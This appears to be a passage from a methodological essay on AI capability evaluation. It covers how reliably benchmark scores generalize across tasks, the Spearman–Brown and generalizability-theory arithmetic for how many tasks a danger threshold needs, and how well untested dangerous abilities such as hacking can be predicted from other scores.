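People also judge a model by watching it work. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how they do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

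For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds, because they saw no link between, for example, a question about a television comedy and one about arithmetic. The researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's beliefs, and used it to select most of the later questions. BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46% of pairs) than after a right one (32%).

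Several confident generalizations turned out to be wrong for Llama 2, an open model from Meta. In each of these cases a correct first answer had made people more confident about the second question:

- Llama 2 worked out how much of an extra $100 of income a household would spend, then got a plain sum of small integers wrong.
- It kept track of which footballers had swapped positions, then failed an almost identical puzzle about the same three players.
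- It knew that Hume based morality on sympathy, then could not pick out which of two short scenarios described something clearly wrong, when one of them was a stabbing.

If a person gave the first answer in each pair, it would be decent evidence of how they would answer the second. Someone who can calculate a marginal propensity to consume can usually add. The football example is different because both questions require the same skill, so the failure shows inconsistency rather than a gap between two abilities.

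Vafa and colleagues also compared eight models by how well people's expectations of each model matched its answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched best, with a score of 0.569. When the scoring represented a cautious user, who relies on a model only if at least 99% sure that it is right, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca came first with 0.392. The researchers attribute this to people seeing a few impressive answers from a strong model and becoming overconfident about the rest.

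That explanation is plausible, but the reversal is weak evidence for it. The gap between first and last was 0.013, from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the comparison used BERT's predictions of people's expectations. The specific failures are stronger evidence. All eight models are now obsolete, and people who use AI every day may have learned to expect different things of it.

### Easy questions in 2026

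*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind benchmark that tests current models for the same kind of surprise. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic.

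On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. A stricter score counts a family of four questions only if the model answers each one correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. On that score, the same five models averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. When one success in four attempts was enough, the top five solved every family, so their remaining failures come from using an ability unreliably rather than lacking it.

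The strict score also gives some support for generalizing from one task to a similar one. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) puts Astra's single-try accuracy at 97.8%. If its errors were scattered at random, it would get all 16 answers in a family right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did so for 92.4% of families, because its errors were concentrated in a few families, with roughly five wrong answers per failed family. A model that gets one question in a family right will therefore very probably get the variants right too. Llama 2's trouble with near-identical football puzzles is no longer typical of the best models.

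The failures are also concentrated in visual perception, which accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helps much less with images than with text. According to Faisal, misjudged positions, directions and paths make up 31% of the errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which uses a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses. An evaluator can plan for such a regular weakness by testing vision separately, but a text-only suite would not reveal it.

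These percentages don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also required "shock value", meaning that a failure had to look absurd next to the model's other abilities. Because of this selection, the exam is good evidence that models still fail some tasks people expect them to manage, but it is poor evidence of how common such tasks are.

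The human raters' accuracy on a single attempt was only 90.8%, lower than the exam's name suggests, even though each original question had to be answered correctly by at least three of four raters. The best models scored at least five points higher than the raters on questions chosen to be easy for people and hard for models. The raters' errors and some of the models' may have been careless slips. The models' 85.8% isn't comparable to the raters' 90.8%, because the models' figure requires 16 correct answers and the raters' requires one.

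### People are uneven too

Morris and colleagues measure jaggedness against a human average because no single person is equally good at everything. Their index is the spread of a model's scores in human standard deviations, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as that average would count as perfectly smooth.

The average of many people's scores, though, is more even across tasks than almost any individual's, because one person's strengths cancel another's weaknesses. It is fairer to compare a model's index with an individual's. For two tasks, the index is half the gap between the standardized scores. If human scores on the tests follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, which is typical of cognitive tests, the gap for a random person has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.5)) = 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's index of 1.50 on mathematics and visual puzzles corresponds to a gap of 3.01,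 and only about 3 people in 1,000 would have a gap at least that large. Gemini 3 Pro's index of 0.91 corresponds to a gap of 1.82, which about 7 people in 100 would match or exceed.

By this rough calculation, almost no human has a profile as uneven as the older Gemini model's, while the newer model's is uneven but less unusual. But the human baseline for mathematics comes from entrants to a selective competition, and the one for puzzles comes from a broader sample. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would be much further above average in mathematics, so their profiles would look more uneven.

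Some of the index's other limits matter especially for dangerous capabilities. Morris and colleagues cap each score, so a model slightly past the cap at hacking gets the same value as one far past it, although safety evaluators most want to detect extreme abilities like the second model's.

Tests with a maximum score compress the index further. The mathematics competition has 15 questions, so a perfect score is only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, and a perfect score on the visual puzzles is 1.57 above. Any model with perfect scores on both would have an index of 0.47, however uneven its abilities were beyond what the tests can measure. This effect may explain part of the apparent smoothing between the two Gemini models, since Gemini 3 Pro was already close to the maximum score in mathematics and had room to improve mainly on the puzzles.

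The result also depends on which tasks the index includes and how the model takes them. Morris and colleagues suggest choosing tasks by cognitive ability, practical skill or effect in actual use, and a model could be smooth on tasks chosen one way and jagged on tasks chosen another. They present their two-task figures to illustrate the method, not to estimate how jagged the models are.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer and different test from the visual puzzles in the index, in the standard set-up that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the same model reached 99.9% with different software connecting it to the test. When a model scores unusually low on one task, the software around it may therefore be part of the reason.

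### Where the premise holds

AI abilities correlate strongly when measured by benchmark averages, where the general factor is at least as strong in models as in people. Success also correlates strongly across close variants of one task, at least for the best current models. Success on one task is a weaker predictor of success on another that merely seems related or easier. The same tasks tend to be hard for different models, and for people over a wide range of difficulty, but a model can fail particular tasks that a person would pass.

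The evidence here doesn't settle whether single tasks correlate less across models than across people. METR compared models across tasks, Vafa and colleagues studied expectations, and the jaggedness index describes one model at a time. A direct test would give the same varied tasks to many models and many people, then calculate the correlations between tasks in each group.

An evaluator who has to predict how a model will do on a task it hasn't been tested on should rely on how earlier models did on that task, rather than on how hard it looks. The most dangerous tasks often have no such record because nobody can safely run them. The evaluator then has to use human judgments of difficulty, which are least dependable for this purpose.

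## How many tasks a general score needs

Developers who want to show that a model's general hacking ability is below some threshold usually cite its average score on a suite of tasks. A different set of hacking tasks would give a somewhat different average. The difference depends on how many tasks the suite contains and how strongly they correlate.

### The Spearman–Brown formula

Suppose that every pair of tasks correlates at *r* across models, and rescale the scores so that each task has a variance of 1. A model's score on a task then has a general part, with variance *r*, which is the same on every task, and a task-specific part, with variance 1 − *r*. Averaging *n* tasks leaves the general part as it was. The task-specific parts are unrelated to each other, so they partly cancel, and their variance shrinks to (1 − *r*)/*n*. The reliability of the average is the general part's share of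 its variance:

reliability = *r* / [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*] = *nr* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published this formula separately in 1910. It also gives the correlation to expect between the averages of two suites, each with *n* different tasks from the same universe. Solving for *n* gives the number of tasks needed for a reliability of *R*:

*n* = *R*(1 − *r*) / [*r*(1 − *R*)]

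| Correlation between tasks | Tasks for reliability 0.8 | Tasks for reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.48 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 81 |

At a reliability of 0.8, the typical error in a model's average is half the typical spread of true levels among the models, and at 0.9 it is a third.

The correlations of 0.79 and 0.48 come from the benchmark data, the first before adjusting for model size and the second after. They are correlations between whole benchmarks, each containing many questions, so the "3 tasks" in the top row are three benchmarks. A single hacking challenge or laboratory protocol probably belongs in the lower half of the table.

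The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of all the tasks the score is meant to cover. Ten software tasks may give a very reliable average, but only for software tasks.

### Case specificity

Medical schools ran into this problem decades ago. A doctor who handles one patient well may handle the next one badly, even in the same specialty. Examiners call this case specificity. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to writing exams in clinical reasoning, conclude that an exam has to sample situations broadly because success on one problem poorly predicts success on another.

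Experienced specialists show the same pattern. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* (2021), Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues had 18 practising anaesthesiologists each manage two simulated emergencies on a manikin. All 18 treated local anaesthetic poisoning. In the other emergency, ten treated malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to anaesthesia, and eight treated hidden internal bleeding. The doctors' scores in the two emergencies correlated at only 0.21 for behaviour, such as communication and decision-making, and 0.22 for technical skill.

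### Splitting a score into its parts

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, measures case specificity by splitting the variation in scores according to its source. In the simplest version there are three sources:

- **Person:** some people do better than others on average.
- **Task:** some tasks are harder than others for everyone.
- **Person-by-task:** some people do better on particular tasks than their own average and the task's difficulty would predict.

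If Ana scores 90 for taking a patient's history and 50 for reading an X-ray, while Ben scores 50 and 90, both students average 70 and so do both tasks, so all the variation in scores is person-by-task.

*The reliability and validity of a portfolio designed as a programmatic assessment* (Roberts, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2014) applied the theory to the marks of 257 medical students in Sydney. Each student completed six assessments during a placement in general practice, including a written project, a teaching session, reports from two supervisors and a multiple-choice test. Differences between students accounted for 11% of the variance in marks, differences in task difficulty for 12%, student-by-task variation for 49%, and the markers for the rest.

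Leaving the markers aside, the variances were 17.18 for students, 17.81 for tasks and 74.42 for student-by-task. When the aim is to rank students, the reliability of an average over *n* tasks is

person variance / (person variance + person-by-task variance / *n*)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula again, with *r* = 17.18 / (17.18 + 74.42), or about 0.19. A reliability of 0.8 requires 4 × 74.42 / 17.18 = 17.3 tasks, so 18 in practice, but the placement had six. When Roberts and colleagues include the markers' disagreements, they estimate that 20 tasks would give a reliability of only 0.72.

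Roberts and colleagues suggest that some students put more effort into some assignments than others, so uneven skill may not explain all of the student-by-task variation. Similarly, an AI's low score on a task could come from poor elicitation rather than a lack of ability.

Tests in schools and the armed forces have produced similar results. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) analysed five sets of practical tests. Schoolchildren worked out which electrical parts were inside sealed boxes, Navy machinist's mates operated equipment in a ship's engine room, and Marine riflemen performed tasks such as setting up a helicopter landing zone.

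| Test | Person-by-task share of variance | Reliability of one task | Tasks for reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on school science | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California state science test | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy engine-room work | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen's work | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

The reliability of one task is the *r* of the Spearman–Brown formula. With these values, the formula gives task counts within one of those in the last column, except for the riflemen, where it gives 30. Trained markers agreed closely in all five studies, so almost all of the measurement error came from the tasks. Even the sealed boxes, which look like six versions of one puzzle, produced considerable person-by-task variation.

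Some of this variation may be day-to-day inconsistency. When 26 of the children did two science tasks in May and again in October, lasting differences in which task suited which child accounted for 32% of the variance. Another 59% came from children doing better on one task in May and on the other in October. According to a follow-up article, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, most studies cannot separate these two sources of variance because examiners usually give each task only once.

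AI evaluators can easily separate a model's inconsistency on a task from its being unusually good or bad at that task, since a model can attempt the same task many times without remembering the earlier attempts. METR's eight runs per task average out most of the inconsistency, but averaging out unusual strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks requires testing the model on other tasks.

### Why a danger threshold takes more tasks

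An examiner who ranks students doesn't need to know how hard the tasks were. If everyone faces the same tasks, a hard set lowers all the marks and leaves the order unchanged. But with a fixed pass mark, a hard set fails students who would have passed an average one. Task difficulty therefore counts as error too, and the reliability becomes

person variance / [person variance + (task variance + person-by-task variance) / *n*]

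For the Sydney portfolio, reaching a reliability of 0.8 now takes 22 tasks instead of 18 (4 × (17.81 + 74.42) / 17.18 = 21.5, rounded up).

A danger threshold works like a pass mark. If a suite happens to be harder than the universe of tasks it represents, every model looks safer than it is. A model that is over the threshold can then score below it, even if the suite ranks all the models correctly.

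The gap between ranking and judging against a fixed mark can be larger for AI. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied generalizability theory to AI agents on nine benchmarks. In one of them, CORE-Bench Hard, agents must reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. If all the models run in the same software, the study's variance estimates imply that reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about 27 tasks for ranking the models and about 38 for judging them against a fixed mark. CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks, which is enough for both, but many capability suites are smaller.

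A developer can avoid the extra testing by making a comparative claim, for example that a new model is no better at hacking than an older one already in use. Both models attempt the same tasks, so the difficulty of those tasks largely cancels out. The safety argument then depends on how good the evidence is that the older model was safe.

Reliability is poorly suited to setting thresholds because it depends on how much the tested models differ from one another. Adding a few very weak models to the sample raises reliability without making the strongest model's score any more certain. Roberts and colleagues, following Cronbach, prefer the standard error, which measures how far a student's score would typically move on another set of tasks. For the six-task portfolio it was 4.74 percentage points. With a pass mark of 57%, a student had to score below about 48% before the examiners could be reasonably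 certain of a fail.

The number of tasks then depends on how far the model is from the mark. Suppose the threshold is a share of the universe's tasks, the suite is a random sample, and each task ends in success or failure. If a model's true success rate is *p* and the threshold is a distance *d* away, the usual 95% margin of error shrinks to *d* when

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Evaluating a model that can do 30% of the tasks requires a suite of 21 tasks if the threshold is 50%, but 323 if the threshold is 35%.

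The correlation between tasks does not appear in this formula because random sampling is enough to justify generalizing from the sampled tasks to the rest. Without a random sample, evaluators have to rely on correlation to argue that results on the tasks they picked predict results on the tasks they didn't. Weak correlation is therefore most harmful when the tasks were poorly chosen.

### What more tasks cannot fix

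Sinz and colleagues concluded that a reliability of 0.70 would take more than 20 emergencies, each marked by two raters. That is surprising, because the Spearman–Brown formula gives only 9 emergencies for a correlation of 0.21.

Much of the difference comes from the raters. One rater may think better of a doctor than the other does, and if the same two people mark every emergency, adding emergencies does not cancel that disagreement. For the eight doctors who treated the bleeding patient, the study's estimates imply that adding emergencies could never raise reliability above about 0.60 for behaviour or 0.67 for technical skill. For the other ten, 10 emergencies would be enough for behaviour and 18 for technical skill. These estimates are rough because they come from so few people, but they make "more than 20" a poor measure of case specificity alone.

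Evaluations that use an AI model to grade written answers have the same problem. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 of these gradings and found that each judge favoured some AI systems over others. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, this limited the reliability of a single current judge to 0.798, even with unlimited questions. The limit rose to 0.986 when judges compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each one.

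For agents, the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions) can bias scores as a rater can. Some models do better in one scaffold and some in another, and most benchmarks in Hardy and colleagues' data had only two. The reliability of model rankings was between 0.15 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark, and adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. For a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

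Reliability was above 0.93 on every benchmark when the researchers ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold instead. That is useful to a company choosing a product. People evaluating dangerous capabilities have to consider what a model could do in a scaffold that someone else builds, so the lower figures are more relevant to them.

Using more benchmarks helped more than using more tasks. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of model rankings from 0.44 to 0.75.

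Estimating any of these figures requires testing many models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ran a similar analysis on four benchmarks of safe behaviour, with five models and four scaffolds. It estimated reliability at 0.25, with a 95% interval of 0 to 0.88. A company that has tested only its own last few models on a new suite cannot know how reliable the suite is.

Narrowing the set of tasks a score is meant to represent can also raise its reliability. St-Onge, Frenette and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple tutorial-based assessments*, studied tutors' ratings of medical students in eight course units. In the first year, student-by-unit variation accounted for 36% of the variance and differences between students for only 10%, yet the reported reliability was 0.84. The researchers were interested only in those eight units, so they counted a student's special strength in a subject such as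 psychiatry as part of what they wanted to measure. If the units had stood for a larger set of subjects, the same data would give a reliability of about 0.59.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. A suite's reliability on its own tasks is weak evidence of how well its score predicts performance on tasks outside the suite, which a safety claim has to cover.

### Many short tasks or a few long ones

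Results from a clinical examination in South Korea seem to suggest the opposite. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) analysed the marks of 439 students who each saw eight cases, mostly actors playing patients. Examiners marked each case on a checklist of about 20 items, such as asking about a particular symptom. Differences between items within cases accounted for 51% to 58% of the variance, and differences between cases for at most 2%. Park and colleagues concluded that adding items would improve reliability more than adding cases.

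That doesn't follow. The large share for items means that some items were harder than others for everyone, which doesn't affect a ranking. The part of case specificity that does affect it is the student-by-case variation. This was only 2% to 3% of the total, but it was larger than the variation between students on all four days of the exam.

On the first day, the variance shares were 1.45 for students, 2.60 for student-by-case and 42.58 for student-by-item, which includes random noise. The exam averaged the student-by-case part over 8 cases, leaving 0.33, and the student-by-item part over 163 items, leaving 0.26. Cases were already the larger source of error. With eight cases, reliability could not exceed 0.82 however many items were added.

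Park and colleagues' projections show the value of extra cases. Ten cases with 18 items each (180 in all) would rank students about as well as eight cases with 30 items each (240 in all). Against a fixed mark, where item difficulty does matter, the eight cases would do slightly better on three of the four days, but spreading 240 items over ten cases would do better still.

Cases cost more than items, of course. Two more would have required another 32 physician examiners and eight actors. If a new case costs *C* times as much as a new item, the best number of items per case for ranking on a fixed budget is

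√(*C* × student-by-item variance / student-by-case variance)

With the first day's figures, this gives about 4 items per case if a case takes no more resources than an item, and about 20 if it takes 25 times as much. The Korean exam's design was therefore sensible if cases took far more resources than items. Fournier and colleagues recommend about three questions per case for their written exams, where an hour is enough for 20 cases and 60 questions. They avoid single-question cases because constantly switching patients tires candidates, which is not a concern with a model.

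In an AI evaluation, a case might be a simulated company network or a codebase, and an item might be one scored step inside it. Scoring 30 steps of an attack on one network is cheaper than building 30 networks, but it gives much less information about a model's general hacking ability. Evaluators usually get a more reliable score from the same budget if they spend it on many short tasks in different settings.

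However, models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so a very precise score on ten-minute tasks may not apply to a week-long attack. Shavelson and colleagues objected to a similar shortcut in schools, where making the tasks more alike would have raised reliability but made them less representative of the subject. A reasonable compromise is to use many short tasks for the general score and a few long ones to check whether models that do well on short tasks also do well on long ones.

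### How different people and models really are

The claim that people perform consistently across tasks while AI models are erratic rests largely on intelligence tests, whose parts correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50. But each part, like an AI benchmark, averages many small items. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two parts with 20 items each would correlate at 0.45 even if the individual items correlated at only 0.04.

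On realistic tasks, the human correlations in these studies were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. They were low partly because medical students and anaesthesiologists have all passed demanding exams, so their abilities vary less. Leading AI models from a single year are also similar in general ability, so these groups may be a fairer comparison for them than the general public.

Hardy and colleagues' variance estimates allow a rough comparison between models and people on single tasks. Among models in the same scaffold, the estimates imply correlations between tasks of 0.02 to 0.25, depending on the benchmark. The correlations for the schoolchildren, sailors and Marines were 0.12 to 0.32. But the models' results were noisier, because each was a single pass or failure, while the people mostly received graded scores. The models' correlations are 0.10 to 0.62 on the statistical scale that Hardy and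 colleagues prefer, which partly corrects for this difference.

Models may be somewhat less consistent than people across realistic tasks, but these data don't establish that, and any difference is much smaller than a comparison with intelligence tests suggests. A single practical task isn't a good measure of a person's general skill either.

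## Predicting a capability that was not tested

A precise general score does not establish whether a model has a specific dangerous capability that nobody tested. Suppose an evaluator has tested a model on coding, mathematics and network administration, and wants to know how well it could sabotage a power plant's control system. The tests help somewhat, because models that do better on them probably do better at sabotage too. But a model may be better or worse at sabotage than one would expect from its other scores, and further tests of other abilities would not show this.

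### The limit on prediction

Suppose that all scores are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across models. Suppose also that *n* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, and that each correlates with the untested ability at *c*. Each test then predicts that ability equally well, so the best linear prediction uses the plain average of the test scores.

The variance of that average is [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*. Its covariance with the untested ability is *c*, the same as for a single test. The share of variance it predicts is the squared covariance divided by both variances, and the ability's own variance is 1, so

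share predicted = *nc*² / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Dividing top and bottom by *n* turns this into *c*² / [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]. Each added test shrinks the (1 − *r*)/*n* term, which comes from the peculiarities of the individual tests, so the share rises towards *c*²/*r* but never exceeds it.

In the simplest case, the untested ability is another task from the same universe as the tests. Then *c* = *r*, and the limit is *r* itself. With unlimited tests, the unpredictable part has a variance of 1 − *r*, and its standard deviation is the unpredictable spread. This spread is 0.46 if *r* is 0.79, as on the July 2026 leaderboard, and 0.72 if *r* is 0.48, as in Kearns's data after the adjustment for model size.

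Now suppose the tests predict that a model is 1 unit below a danger threshold, where a unit is the standard deviation of the ability across models. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, the model is really above the threshold with a probability of 1.5% at *r* = 0.79 and 8.3% at *r* = 0.48. With fewer tests, the chances are somewhat higher:

| Number of tests | Share predicted, *r* = 0.79 | Chance of being over | Share predicted, *r* = 0.48 | Chance of being over |
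|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 5.1% | 23% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 75% | 2.3% | 39% | 9.9% |
| 20 | 78% | 1.7% | 46% | 8.8% |
| Unlimited | 79% | 1.5% | 48% | 8.3% |

After the first few tests, a wider margin helps much more than further testing. With five tests and a correlation of 0.48, adding unlimited tests would lower the chance from 9.9% to 8.3%. Moving the threshold to 2 units above the prediction would lower it to 0.5%.

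Prediction is worse when the dangerous ability differs from everything in the suite. If the tests correlate with one another at 0.79 but with the dangerous ability at only 0.4, one test predicts 16% of the variance in that ability. Unlimited tests would make the general score extremely reliable but would still predict only 20%. Even with unlimited tests, a model predicted to be 1 unit below the threshold would be over it about 13% of the time.

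Tests that correlate less with one another would predict the dangerous ability better, provided each one still correlated with that ability at 0.4. Ten such tests predict 20% of the variance if they correlate with one another at 0.79, because they mostly repeat the same information, but 43% if they correlate at 0.3. Weak correlation within a suite can therefore improve prediction, although it makes the general score less reliable.

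### Why the correlation is the wrong figure to report

As the leaderboard data showed, the correlation falls when a sample contains only similar models. The predictions don't necessarily get worse.

Suppose models' scores on a hacking test have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so their variance is 400. If the correlation between tests is 0.79, general ability accounts for 316 of that variance and the task-specific part accounts for the other 84. The part of the scores that general ability doesn't predict therefore has a standard deviation of √84, or about 9.2 points.

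If we keep only models from the past few months, whose general ability is half as spread out, the shared variance falls by three quarters, from 316 to 79. The correlation falls to 79 / (79 + 84), or about 0.48. The task-specific variance is still 84, so the unpredictable spread is still 9.2 points.

A model predicted to score 20 points below a danger threshold therefore has the same 1.5% probability of being over it whichever sample the evaluator uses. The earlier figure of 8.3% was for a margin of one standard deviation, which is only about 13 points in the narrower sample. An evaluator who switches to recent models and sees the correlation drop to 0.48 may wrongly conclude that prediction has become much worse, because the prediction error is now being compared with a smaller standard deviation.

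Overestimating how well one capability predicts another is more dangerous than underestimating it. Adding a few very weak models to the sample can lead to this mistake, because it raises the correlation, just as it raises reliability, without improving predictions about the newest model.

A useful report would give the predicted score, the unpredictable spread and the distance to the threshold, all in the same units. With a spread of 9.2 points, the predicted score must be about 28 points below the threshold to keep the chance of the actual score being over it below 1 in 1,000. The correlation is only an intermediate step in calculating the spread.

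### Predictions checked against real scores

These calculations assume that the correlations are known. Several researchers have tested predictions more directly by hiding scores that models had already received and trying to predict them from other scores.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) was an influential early attempt to predict untested capabilities. It used the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. One principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and three, roughly representing general ability, reasoning and programming, explained about 97%. Within a model family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

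Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts the components into a score on a harder test:

score = σ(β₁*S*₁ + β₂*S*₂ + β₃*S*₃ + α)

Here *S*₁ to *S*₃ are a model's values on the three components, the βs are weights, α is a constant and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve only to weak models, and it accurately predicted the much stronger GPT-4's scores on two tests of acting as an agent. Programming ability mattered most in these predictions.

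That was an impressive result for 2024, and it suggested that agent skills would not appear unpredictably. But the researchers used weak models' scores on the same agent tests to set the weights, so they were predicting a new model's score on an old test. An evaluator worried about a new kind of attack may have no earlier scores for setting the weights.

Zhu ran a similar test on the July 2026 leaderboard. It used the 96 configurations with complete scores and hid, one at a time, each of the four benchmarks that resemble paid work. A regression then predicted the hidden scores from the other eleven benchmarks, for configurations left out of the fit:

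| Information used | Variance explained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% | 0.74 |
| Average of the other eleven scores | 77% | 0.47 |
| Three factors from the other eleven scores | 81% | 0.43 |

The errors are in standard deviations, so they can be compared with the unpredictable spreads above. With *n* = 11 and *c* = *r* = 0.79, the formula predicts 77%, almost exactly the result in the middle row. The match is partly luck, since the real correlations are not all equal, but it suggests the formula is a reasonable guide for tests like these.

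The three factors predict slightly better than a plain average, but the average is nearly as good for most purposes. For a model predicted to be 1 unit below a threshold, the chance that it is actually above the threshold is about 1.7% with the average and 1.0% with the three factors. The average did better when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, although those methods fitted the hidden scores worse overall.

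Zhu's test was fairly easy in one respect, because when Zhu hid one work-like benchmark, the other three were still available. Zhu notes that hiding all four at once would have been a sharper test. It would also better match the situation of an evaluator who has never measured anything like the dangerous ability.

Predictions also get much worse with patchier data. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, trained a neural network to fill the gaps in tables of numbers. One of their trials used four tables of AI benchmark scores. For each held-out model, they revealed its scores on up to 15 chosen tests and predicted the rest, using both their network and a standard regression. The table below shows the smaller of the two errors, along with the chance it implies of being over a threshold 1 unit above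 the prediction, if errors follow a bell curve:

| Scores to predict | Earlier and held-out models | Typical error | Chance of being over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 exam subjects from MMLU | 5,452 | 0.27 | 0.01% |
| 56 text-embedding tasks | 263 | 0.40 | 0.6% |
| 114 benchmarks from nine collections | 118 | 0.61 | 5% |
| 49 benchmarks from papers and model descriptions | 83 | 0.91 | 14% |

The exam subjects are easy to predict because they are parts of a single test taken by thousands of models. The last two tables are more like the records a safety evaluator would have, with varied benchmarks and about two thirds of the scores missing. In the last table, the standard regression's error was 1.18, close to the error from guessing that every model is average. The network's error was 0.91, about a quarter lower than the regression's.

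### From general ability to hacking

Hacking is the dangerous capability with the most public scores, and the evidence on predicting it is mixed. *CyberGym* (2025) tested AI agents on real-world cybersecurity tasks. Several of the models were specialised in fixing software bugs and had done well on SWE-bench, a popular test of that skill. They solved at most 2% of the CyberGym tasks.

Predicting these models' hacking skill from their SWE-bench scores would have given badly wrong results. Developers had trained the models for software engineering, which raised their SWE-bench scores more than their hacking skill. A broad average over many tests might have predicted hacking skill better, because the specialised training would have affected a smaller share of those tests.

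All the models together solved 27.2% of the tasks, and different models tended to solve different ones. So even a model's score on other hacking tasks may be a poor predictor of whether it can exploit one particular flaw.

Epoch AI's general capability index offers a more systematic way to make such forecasts. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its index value. The scatter of actual scores around the curve shows how much they vary in ways the index doesn't predict. Where the curve is steep, a small error in the index also produces a large error in the predicted score.

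Epoch AI built a separate index for hacking from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* concluded that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, which are working attacks that use a software flaw. A real attacker also has to find the flaw. The benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, so a claim about finding flaws would still depend on how strongly the two abilities are correlated.

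Another approach is to extrapolate from earlier models' progress at hacking itself, as AISI did with the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Newer models, including Mythos Preview, later surpassed AISI's projections.

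That revision shortens the time a safety margin lasts. If the length doubles every 8 months, it grows about 2.8-fold in a year. If it doubles every 4.7 months, a margin sized for that year of growth would run out in about seven months.

*The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives a calmer account, describing the cyber abilities of the latest models as part of a longstanding trend rather than an unexpected jump. Both accounts may be right about the direction, since hacking ability had been rising for years. But a developer predicting whether its next model will cross a threshold also needs to know the speed, and AISI's estimate of it changed by almost half in three months.

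The dangerous task's correlation with the tests, *c* in the formula, is harder to estimate for biological weapons. An evaluator can estimate how well general scores predict performance on a safe proxy task, but has to base *c* on a judgment about how good the proxy is.

### Choosing tests that predict well

If the correlations are known, an evaluator can pick the tests that best predict an untested capability. The usual method is greedy selection, which adds one test at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the prediction.

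Suppose one set of exploit-writing puzzles correlates with the target at 0.80, a second set of similar puzzles at 0.78, and a network administration test at 0.60. The first set alone predicts 64% of the variance in the target. If the administration test correlates with the first set at 0.4, adding it raises the share to 73%. Adding the second set instead raises the share only to 64.4% if the two sets correlate at 0.95, even though the second set correlates more strongly with the target than the administration test does.

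Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, compared several versions of this idea on eleven tables of benchmark scores. Smola's general formula for the predicted share allows every pair of tests to have a different correlation:

share predicted = **c**ᵀ**R**⁻¹**c**

Here **c** lists the correlations between the target and the chosen tests, and **R** is the table of correlations among those tests. When all the correlations are equal, this reduces to the simpler formula.

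Smola's best methods choose the tests that best predict all the other scores. Methods borrowed from sensor placement, which maximise the information in the chosen scores, did worse. One of these, the mutual information rule, usually chose the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto first. Smola estimated that the other benchmarks together predicted 95% of the variance in Arena-Hard-Auto's scores, but it predicted only 17% of the variance in theirs. MMLU's astronomy questions alone predicted 53%.

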